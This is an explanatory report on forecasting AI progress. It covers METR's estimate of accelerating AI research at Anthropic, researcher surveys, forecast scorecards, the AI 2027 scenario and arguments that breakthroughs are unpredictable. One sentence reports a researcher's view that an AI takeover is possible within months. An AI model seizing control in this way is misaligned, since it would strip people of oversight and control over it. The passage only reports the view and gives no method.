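AI can also push the trend upwards if it helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more. METR tried to measure this effect at Anthropic, a leading developer, by spending eleven weeks examining internal data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing, and by interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

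The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't fully check this reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

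The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024). OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length. Nobody credited AI assistance for that speedup, since coding agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models made a similar jump in late 2025, so Anthropic may have gained from the same training method a year later. On this reading, each company sped up once and then continued at a steady pace. METR's view is partly compatible with this, because it thinks factors other than AI probably played a larger role in late 2025 than they do now.

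A single year of faster progress is consistent with both explanations, but they lead to very different forecasts. A new training method would raise the rate once, and the trend would continue as a steeper exponential. If AI assistance is the cause, each improvement can contribute to the next, and the doubling time may keep falling.

Even specialists in modelling this feedback did not foresee its apparent size. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated that METR's findings imply an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most aggressive version of the group's own model, less than three months old, had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. Either METR's estimate is too high or the model was badly wrong about the near future.

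OpenAI's pretraining data also seem to show an acceleration. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's published losses for 13 models, measured on some of its own code that it had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Under a scaling law, the yearly fall should instead get smaller if compute grows by a constant factor every year, because each year's growth removes a constant share of the remaining gap between the loss and its lower limit.

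The commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks that OpenAI was catching up after struggling for two years to scale up its pretraining, and that solving the problem let it apply two years of ordinary research all at once. If so, the slow line understates the pace of research and the steep line overstates it, so neither is a good basis for a forecast. Two broad indices of capability also show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they benefit from producing more text as they work, so a model can get much better at predicting text without an equal gain in what it achieves when it has room to reason.

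### Reasoning from the brain instead

All these forecasts start from something AI can already do. In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Epoch AI, 2025), Erdil argues that this is the wrong starting point for forecasts more than a few years ahead. Erdil contrasts extrapolating from past capabilities and their rate of change with estimating how hard a task is in itself, using what is known about the human brain, the available training data and the cost of telling a model whether it has succeeded.

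Erdil's case against relying on the first method is mostly historical. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne expected computers to do well where a programmer could specify rules for every contingency. Systems that learned from examples soon proved them wrong. Economists then began to describe AI as a cheap source of predictions, which fit the systems of the mid-2010s but gave little hint of models that write essays and software. AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do omitted question answering, image generation, programming and mathematics.

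The same habit can produce precise economic forecasts. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to output over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, the calculation multiplies the 20% of tasks exposed to language models by the 23% of those assumed to be worth automating and a cost saving of 15%. Erdil considers this reasonable for better versions of current language models, but not for whatever AI exists in ten years, because the 20% includes only tasks that today's kind of system could do.

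For tasks that AI can't yet do at all, Erdil reasons from the human brain, which can do them. The brain gives rough upper limits on what a machine should need: about 10¹⁵ operations per second to run, about 10²⁴ FLOP to train (a brain's computation over thirty years), and as much data as a person takes in over a lifetime. Developers can already supply these for most tasks, but they lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Evolution found one, and Erdil estimates that the search took at most 10⁴⁵ FLOP.

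Erdil turns this into a probability by placing the computation needed to find a good enough algorithm between the total that developers have already spent, taken here as 10³⁰ FLOP, and 10⁴⁵ FLOP. Erdil treats each of the fifteen factors of ten in that range as equally likely to contain the answer. If total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover three of the fifteen, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true chance is higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

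The number depends heavily on the assumption that each factor of ten is equally likely, which Erdil supports only by calling it a conservative way to handle ignorance. It also depends on the starting point. Erdil allows that developers may have used as little as 10²⁶ FLOP so far, which would make the first figure 16%. Research also may not resemble a blind evolutionary search. The method is better for showing that an ability is physically possible than for predicting when it will arrive.

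An earlier model shows how such estimates become outdated. In 2020 Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a long draft report that used "biological anchors" to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. The anchors were guesses at the compute needed to train such a system, ranging from about 10²⁴ FLOP, based on the computation a human brain does by adulthood, to about 10⁴¹, based on the computation done by all nervous systems over evolutionary history. Cotra weighted each anchor, then estimated when developers could afford that much compute as chips got cheaper, algorithms improved and budgets grew.

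Developers passed 10²⁴ FLOP in the early 2020s without producing anything of the kind, which counts against the lowest anchor in its simplest form. But algorithms improved faster than the model assumed. The model remains important because it made forecasters state their assumptions about compute, but a forecast made in 2026 should use the direct measurements of AI's effect on research that are now available.

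### How far ahead each method is useful

Developers can trust a scaling law to predict loss, but only loss, for the next training run and perhaps the next few, if they keep to a similar method. OpenAI's sudden change of pace is a reason not to use the dates of past models to predict the loss of models several years away.

The trend in time horizons is useful for forecasting about a year ahead, or two years with wide margins of error. When Cotra made a forecast in January 2026, the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. METR's November figure was 27 hours. It came from different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but the trend was at least a quarter too low, which is a respectable result for a forecast of about a year. Forecasts based on METR's two doubling times differ by a factor of nine after two years. After three years, one gives a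 time horizon of six months and the other gives fourteen years.

Reasoning from the difficulty of tasks is more useful over ten or twenty years, but only for judging what may become possible. It gives lawmakers good reason to doubt that a mental task people can do will stay beyond machines until 2046. It can't predict the year a machine will first do that task, and lawmakers have no other sound way to find that year for a rule that depends on it.

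## What AI researchers and forecasters predicted, and what happened

Researchers have been predicting when AI will first succeed at particular tasks since the field began, but no method gives lawmakers a reliable year. Surveys have collected dates from thousands of researchers, and forecasting panels have predicted test scores, company revenues and effects on jobs. Enough of the predicted dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what happened. Some of the field's founders expected far too much of AI, but most forecasters over the past two years underestimated its abilities.

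### Four surveys of AI researchers

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed people who had published at leading AI venues. The project's *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352, 738, 2,778 and 1,580 respondents for those years. For the 2023 survey, the project wrote to about 20,000 researchers, and 15% took part. To avoid hearing mainly from people with strong opinions about AI risk, it paid participants and, according to the *FAQ* on its methods, described the topic in the invitation only as the future of AI progress.

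The survey's main question concerns high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition covers what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and excludes tasks such as jury service, for which being human is an advantage in itself.

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked half the respondents for the years by which HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They asked the other half for the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. They fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three answers, which gave the probability that HLMI would be feasible by each future year, and then averaged the curves. The headline date is the year in which the average reaches 50%. If three people's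 curves gave chances of 5%, 55% and 90% for 2047, the headline date would be 2047, although none of the three had given that year a 50% chance.

The survey also asks about full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* lists the dates from the first three surveys:

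| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by thirteen in the year after ChatGPT's launch. AI Impacts had widened its survey pool from two publication venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that this made no notable difference. Because the questions stayed almost the same, the shift is better evidence that researchers' opinions changed than either forecast is of when HLMI will arrive.

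The shift was also oddly uneven, because researchers changed their forecasts for the end point much more than their forecasts for the steps toward it. Both surveys asked about the same 32 tasks, and on average researchers expected AI to do them only one year sooner in 2023 than in 2022. They expected 11 of the 32 later.

Experts in an earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), had given earlier dates. Their median estimate was a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075.

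AI Impacts published the results of its 2024 survey in 2026, under a title that ends "sooner than we thought". Reviews that stop at the 2023 survey, including the one Sarma and colleagues published in April 2026, are one survey out of date.

### Why two similar questions gave dates 69 years apart

Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey expected full automation of labour 69 years later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The two should arrive at about the same time, because most occupations are bundles of tasks, and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. AI Impacts randomly assigned the two questions to different people, so no individual respondent gave both of the inconsistent forecasts.

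The gap appears in the raw answers, so the averaging did not create it. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports that when researchers were asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, the median answer was 20 years for HLMI and 70 for full automation. When they were asked for the chance within 20 years, the median answer was 30% for HLMI and 2% for full automation.

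Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question includes an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about full automation comes after others about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The word "occupation" may also make respondents think of physical work, or of employers replacing staff, although they were instructed to consider only feasibility. The earlier questions seem a more likely cause than the assumption about science, because thinking about specific jobs brings many obstacles to mind. For the assumption about science to explain a gap of seven decades, respondents would have to expect an extraordinary amount of disruption.

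Forecasts also depended on the form of the answer. In 2023, researchers who named years for high-level machine intelligence gave it a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years reached 50% at 34 years. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, so they weight them equally.

Adamczewski combined the HLMI and full-automation answers and took the median of the individual curves instead of the mean. This gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski has very low confidence in the choice of median over mean, but the exercise shows how much the forecast depends on it. The same survey can support a 50% chance by 2047, 2073 or 2116, and Adamczewski found that people quote the HLMI result far more often than the later full-automation result.

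The researchers disagreed a great deal about each of these dates. Adamczewski calculated that a quarter of them gave full automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

### Forecasts for the end of 2025

Nobody can check a forecast for 2047 yet, but some shorter-term forecasts can already be checked. The AI Digest, a website about AI, asked 421 people to forecast where several AI measures would stand at the end of 2025. Most had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results.

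| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
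| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five test forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The revenue forecast was too low by nearly half, and the forecast of public concern was about three times too high.

The forecasters also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. A 30% forecast isn't necessarily wrong when the event happens, but the written explanations suggest a mistake. Many forecasters doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with such weapons. By Epoch AI's reading, GPT-5.2 seems to have reached that level, which matters more for precautionary policy than any of the test scores.

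People who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better on these questions than people who expected it later, so success at predicting next year's scores is a poor guide to whose forecasts for the following decades to trust.

### LEAP and Todd's scorecard

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. It collects probability forecasts from AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters". *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) defines superforecasters mainly as people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. They earned that title mostly by forecasting geopolitical events.

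LEAP's median expert thinks that by 2040 AI will be comparable to a "technology of the century". Wording caused trouble here too. The comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record a correction to how it reported one question. Panellists had been asked to predict how people would later judge AI's progress, rather than to give their own probability that the progress would happen.

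Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, scored several groups' forecasts fourteen months later in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI most. Experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months typically took six to eighteen months.

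Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts. AI systems reached about 40% by the end of 2025 (consistent with Epoch AI's figure) and 94% by September 2026. The AI Digest's respondents had predicted 40% for the end of 2025, so some people who followed the field closely could foresee the rise. Todd also predicted 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, but AI had scored 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April.

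Revenue also exceeded the forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misread the benchmarks. On the curve that scores had been following, a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, so scores on a test can look negligible until shortly before AI masters it.

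The scorecard exaggerates the pattern because Todd was writing in October 2026 about several forecasts for the end of December. A scorer can call such a forecast too low as soon as AI beats it, but can't call it too high until the date arrives. Todd's prediction that leading companies' revenue would reach $225 billion by the end of the year looks like an overestimate, but it was still open. But scores on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro exceeded Todd's forecasts by far too much for the timing to be the whole explanation.

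AI may also have caught up with the forecasters. In February 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published LEAP's fifth wave. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), it included a question about when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's own test. Later that year, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had probably matched them.

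### A mathematics problem expected in 2054

The largest forecasting error Todd describes is in mathematics. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to solve a long-standing open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Their answer was 27 years, or about 2050. Todd reports that by December 2024, after another year of progress, their median estimate was slightly later, at about 2054.

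In September 2026, OpenAI's AI seems to have solved the Millennium Prize problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. That was 21 months after the survey and about 28 years before the median predicted date, although Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. By October, AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

Very few people predicted this. Todd had put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027, reasoning that there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and producing original ideas. One exception was Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who predicted it in July 2025, a forecast the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

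A median of 2054 does not rule out 2026, and a forecaster who gives many events a 5% chance should expect a few of them to happen. Todd also picked a particularly striking task from the dozens in the survey, so this example does not show that researchers' other dates are all 28 years too late. But experts who thought the task was three decades off were advising governments when it was apparently less than two years away, and a reader could not have known that from their answers.

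### Predictions that were too early

For most of AI's history, the embarrassing predictions were too optimistic. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, wrote that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that by 1985 machines would be capable of any work a man can do, which is close to the modern definition of HLMI.

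Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive for *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after they were writing, whatever the decade. Experts' predictions were similar to those of non-experts, and predictions that had already failed were similar to the rest. The HLMI date from the 2023 survey, 24 years ahead, falls inside the same range. It could still be right, but people have predicted similar distances before with little evidence.

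More recent predictions have also failed. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. He drew a conclusion about employment from a claim about capability. Radiologists are still at work, because reading images is only part of their job, and regulators, insurers and hospital managers have to approve a machine that does it well before it can replace anyone.

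AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026 and marked four as misses: the one about radiologists, that AI would write 90% of code, that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The one success was a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The site is anonymous and deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Its verdicts are also debatable. It marks the prediction about agents as a failure, but the people who made a similar prediction, that coding AIs would work more like employees in 2025, judged theirs fairly accurate.

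Todd and most of the other forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and so far they have been right, even though AI use grew slightly faster than expected. Most forecasters thought AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the true figure was 5.7%.

An earlier analysis of AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, reported by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

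### *AI 2027* and its authors' changing dates

The best-known recent forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), is a month-by-month story of how companies might automate their own AI research and reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by the end of 2027. It includes many numbers that readers can check.

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who both helped write the AI 2027 scenario, estimated that progress on its measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, so a year of events in the story took about a year and a half. By August the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best score was 74.5%. It also predicted that China's government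 would merge the country's AI projects in mid-2026, which seems not to have happened. But it underestimated revenue. Todd notes that it predicted annualised revenue of $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

A scenario that many readers dismissed as extreme thus came closer than most sober forecasts, though it was still too fast overall.

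The title *AI 2027* caused confusion because 2027 was the authors' mode, the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates by which they gave the event a 50% chance of having happened, were later. When they published a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new median and reported a long delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects this error and lists Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland's forecasts over the years. The table gives their medians for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The final row applies the shift of about a year and a half reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

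| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | mid-2029 | mid-2033 |

Both men moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. The April change came partly from new METR data, which led them to assume faster growth in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. It also reflected Kokotajlo's impression of a new Anthropic model. He had thought that AI would need to handle tasks that take a person about three years before a company would rather give up its human programmers than its AI ones. He cut this to one year after seeing how good the model was.

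In August the group barely changed its dates. By then it had added two more methods of estimating when AI would automate coding, and it was somewhat more confident because all three produced similar results.

In November, METR reported that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier. They now expect that sometime in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI systems alone for its research than on the best human researchers without AI. Each gives a chance of between 35% and 65% that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In January, Lifland had given even odds that AGI would arrive before 2035.

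The two forecasts aren't strictly comparable, because since August the group has assumed that nobody deliberately slows development. This assumption can explain only a small part of the change, since some of the authors were already making it.

### Doubts about the latest dates

Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that experts said superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, writes that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months, and that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics.

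Sceptics can first point out how much depends on a single report. Lifland and colleagues say METR's findings influenced them more than anything else, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Several of the simple extrapolations that support a date in 2027 or 2028 also use AI workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, or figures that Anthropic chose to publish. Lifland and colleagues warn that the workers may be too enthusiastic. If the inputs share a bias, agreement between the methods adds little evidence. The same group had been reassured by such agreement in August, three months before its dates jumped.

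A second doubt is that the forecasts depend on assumptions nobody can measure. After the pseudonymous writer titotal criticised the model behind *AI 2027*, a reader tested its December 2025 successor by changing one setting, which controls whether each doubling of the coding time horizon is easier than the last. When the reader made every doubling equally hard, the predicted arrival of automated coding moved to 2042. The reply was that the model still needed to be validated against actual data. The group has since added methods that are less sensitive to this setting, so the criticism applies less to the newer dates.

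Forecasts from inside the industry deserve particular suspicion because companies gain from sounding close to a breakthrough. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI" by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true. That estimate predates METR's report. The paper still gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction that events could prove wrong.

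### Correcting for the errors

These forecasts erred in both directions, so a planner cannot correct them by adding a few years to each. Simon's date for machines that can do any work was at least four decades too early, and the surveyed researchers' date for a major mathematical proof looks nearly three decades too late. The subject of a forecast is a better guide to its likely error. Recent forecasts tended to be too low for tests with checkable answers and for AI companies' revenue, and too high for the replacement of whole professions and for public alarm. For a rule against dangerous capabilities, a forecast that is too low does more harm, because the capability arrives before the rule meant to anticipate it.

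If forecasters take full account of what they know, new evidence should push their dates later about as often as earlier. Lifland's median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031, which suggests that each revision was too small. It then moved four years later in seven months, and in 2026 it mostly moved earlier again. Lifland was right to revise the forecast when the evidence changed, but a legislature that had written the January 2026 median into a statute would have had the wrong date by April and a much more dangerous one by November.

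## Why scientific breakthroughs are hard to predict

Forecasters keep revising their dates partly because AI advances through new ideas as well as larger budgets. A breakthrough is a new idea or method that changes what is possible and that nobody could have found by extending the existing trend. The philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre argued that such ideas are unpredictable in principle. If they are right, better forecasting will not enable a legislature to know what AI will be like in 2046. Even then, a forecast can be useful without describing the new idea.

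### What Popper and MacIntyre argued

Popper wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against the belief, which he found above all in Marxism, that history follows laws that let us work out its future. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism*, takes five steps from the book's preface:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
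3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore there can be no theoretical history that works the way theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicism, which set out to build one, fails.

Few people dispute the first step. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation based on the population growth and farming of his day, and could not have known how much more food later farmers would learn to grow. The step is even harder to dispute for AI, since a model's abilities depend directly on what its developers have learned about building models.

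The second step is the contentious one. Popper's short defence is that anyone who knew today what science will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. He also argued formally that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can deduce its own future results before it reaches them.

MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) makes the same point with a story. Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years, and a companion asks what a wheel is. To answer, the first person has to describe a rim, a hub and an axle, and so invents the wheel instead of predicting its invention. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, a summary of part of the book, lists three more reasons why human affairs are unpredictable. People can't foresee all their own decisions, they try to outguess one another, and trivial accidents can have large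 effects. All three apply to AI companies, which may hurry or delay a model because of what a rival did that week.

Both philosophers accepted that some things can be predicted. Popper thought economists can predict the effects of some policies under stated conditions. Dallas Baptist University's *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, a study outline, notes that MacIntyre allowed for predictions based on schedules, statistical regularities and the ordinary workings of nature. It also records his warning that historians can often explain an invention afterwards even though nobody could have predicted it.

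### Predicting a solution without having it

The usual reply to Popper is that people can foresee that a problem will be solved without knowing the solution. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* gives the example of people who predicted television at the start of the twentieth century without knowing how to make a set. MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could likewise have predicted, without describing a wheel, that somebody would find an easier way to move a heavy load than dragging it. Many useful forecasts about AI have this form. A forecast that AI will be able to carry out a cyberattack unaided can be right even if the forecaster is wrong about how the system will work, and a regulator usually needs to know what the system will be able to do more than how it will do it.

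Mises Wire argues instead that Popper made the second premise true by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, nobody can have it now. Similarly, students don't know the answers to exam questions they can't answer, but this doesn't prove that the exam contains any such questions. Mises Wire still expects unforeseen discoveries to shape the future because so many did in the past. This track record seems a better basis for the claim than Popper's premise. Surprises in AI are likely because they have been common, and evidence that they were becoming rare would be a reason to expect fewer.

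The reply to Popper works only if somebody has thought of the problem and has some reason to believe it can be solved. Wilhelm Röntgen was not looking for a way to photograph bones when he discovered X-rays in 1895, and alchemists spent centuries expecting to turn lead into gold by chemistry. As Erdil argues, the human brain shows that the mental tasks people can do have a solution. But it is not evidence that the same is true of abilities people lack, and nobody can list all of those in advance.

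### Whether, when, what kind and with what effects

A forecast can be right about whether a breakthrough will come, when it will come, what kind it will be or what effects it will have, but being right about one of these is little guarantee of being right about the others. In October 1903 the *New York Times* suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working flying machine in one to ten million years. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* points out that the Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later. The newspaper was right that flight would come, but even its lower estimate was too long by a factor of more than five million.

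Atomic energy is the best-known case. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. His view was reasonable given the methods of the day. Physicists were firing protons at atoms, and so few hit a nucleus that the process used far more energy than it released. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech the next day and soon thought of another method. If a nucleus hit by one neutron released two, those could hit two more nuclei, and the reaction would sustain itself.

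Szilard was right that a chain reaction was possible, and he saw early on that it could produce an explosion, but he did not know which element would work. By December 1938 he was so doubtful that he told the British Admiralty, which held his patent, that it no longer needed to maintain it. That same month, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. In 1939 Szilard helped write a letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs, but, as If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies notes, he could not have said that the first would be ready in six years. The letter also suggested that such bombs might be too heavy to carry by air. The book is a work of advocacy against superhuman AI, and its example is selected to suit its case, but the history supports its narrower point that the first person to foresee a technology can still be unable to predict when it will arrive.

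A lawmaker who assumes that current models show the limits of AI makes the same mistake as Rutherford, who treated the limits of one method as the limits of atomic energy.

The effects of the transformer were harder to foresee. Eight researchers, most of them at Google, described this neural network design in a June 2017 paper. The leading translation systems then read a sentence one word at a time. A transformer compares all the words with one another at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, so developers could train it on far more text. The researchers tested it mainly on translation, and it scored 28.4 on a standard English-to-German test, about two points higher than the best earlier system. They hoped to extend it to images, audio and video. A forecaster in 2016 could have expected a faster replacement for word-by-word networks. But even after the paper appeared,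 a two-point gain in translation gave little reason to expect that most generative AI would soon use this design.

Norman argues in *You can't predict the future by inventing it* that nobody can predict the long-term impact of an invention. The transformer is an example, but atomic energy is a partial exception. H. G. Wells described cities destroyed by "atomic bombs" in a 1914 novel, when nobody knew how to make one.

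The reasoning models of 2024 were the most foreseeable of these cases. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, having trained it by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematical olympiad, o1 solved 74% of the problems, while OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12%. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method four months later. Game-playing programs had used reinforcement learning for years before o1, and researchers had shown in 2022 that language models solve more arithmetic problems when they write out their steps. A well-informed forecaster in 2023 could have named the kind of breakthrough and even predicted that it would help most where a computer can check the answers. The date and the size of the gain were much harder to predict.

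The date of a breakthrough is often hard to predict because the technology depends on one missing part. Evans's *Not even wrong* mentions an essay in which the inventor Hiram Maxim wrote that he had everything about flight working in the late nineteenth century. But Maxim was using steam engines, and the light petrol engines he lacked came from people who mostly had other uses in mind. The date is easier to estimate when the missing part is improving at a measured rate. Evans points out that someone who tried an early pocket computer could have relied on Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, to make such devices useful eventually. No foreseeable development would have done the same for the rocket belt. Similarly, a forecaster can estimate when an AI system will arrive if it needs only more computing power, but not if it also needs an idea nobody has had.

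### The arithmetic of rare events

Even when nobody can predict the date of a breakthrough, the chance of one arriving over a long period can be high. Suppose that breakthroughs arrive at random, once every ten years on average, and that no year is likelier than any other. The chance of at least one in *t* years is then:

1 − e^(−t/10)

Here e is about 2.718. The formula gives 18% for two years and 86% for twenty. The table also shows results for more and less frequent breakthroughs.

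| Average time between breakthroughs | Chance of at least one in 2 years | In 5 years | In 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 33% | 63% | 98% |
| 10 years | 18% | 39% | 86% |
| 30 years | 6% | 15% | 49% |

Even if breakthroughs were known to arrive at random, once every ten years on average, the date of the next one would be hard to predict. There would be a 5% chance of a breakthrough within six months and a 5% chance of waiting more than thirty years. After ten years without one, the expected wait would still be another ten years. At that rate, a breakthrough would be unlikely before a government's next election but likely during the life of a twenty-year law.

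Estimating the chance of another breakthrough from the rate of past ones depends on several assumptions, and the rate itself is the easiest to dispute. A list of breakthroughs from the past twenty years might include the 2012 image-recognition network that convinced most AI researchers to use neural networks, the transformer, and the reasoning models. Three in twenty years gives a 95% chance of at least one in the next twenty. A stricter judge might count the last two as refinements of the first, which lowers the chance to 63%. Both counts use examples chosen after seeing which ideas succeeded.

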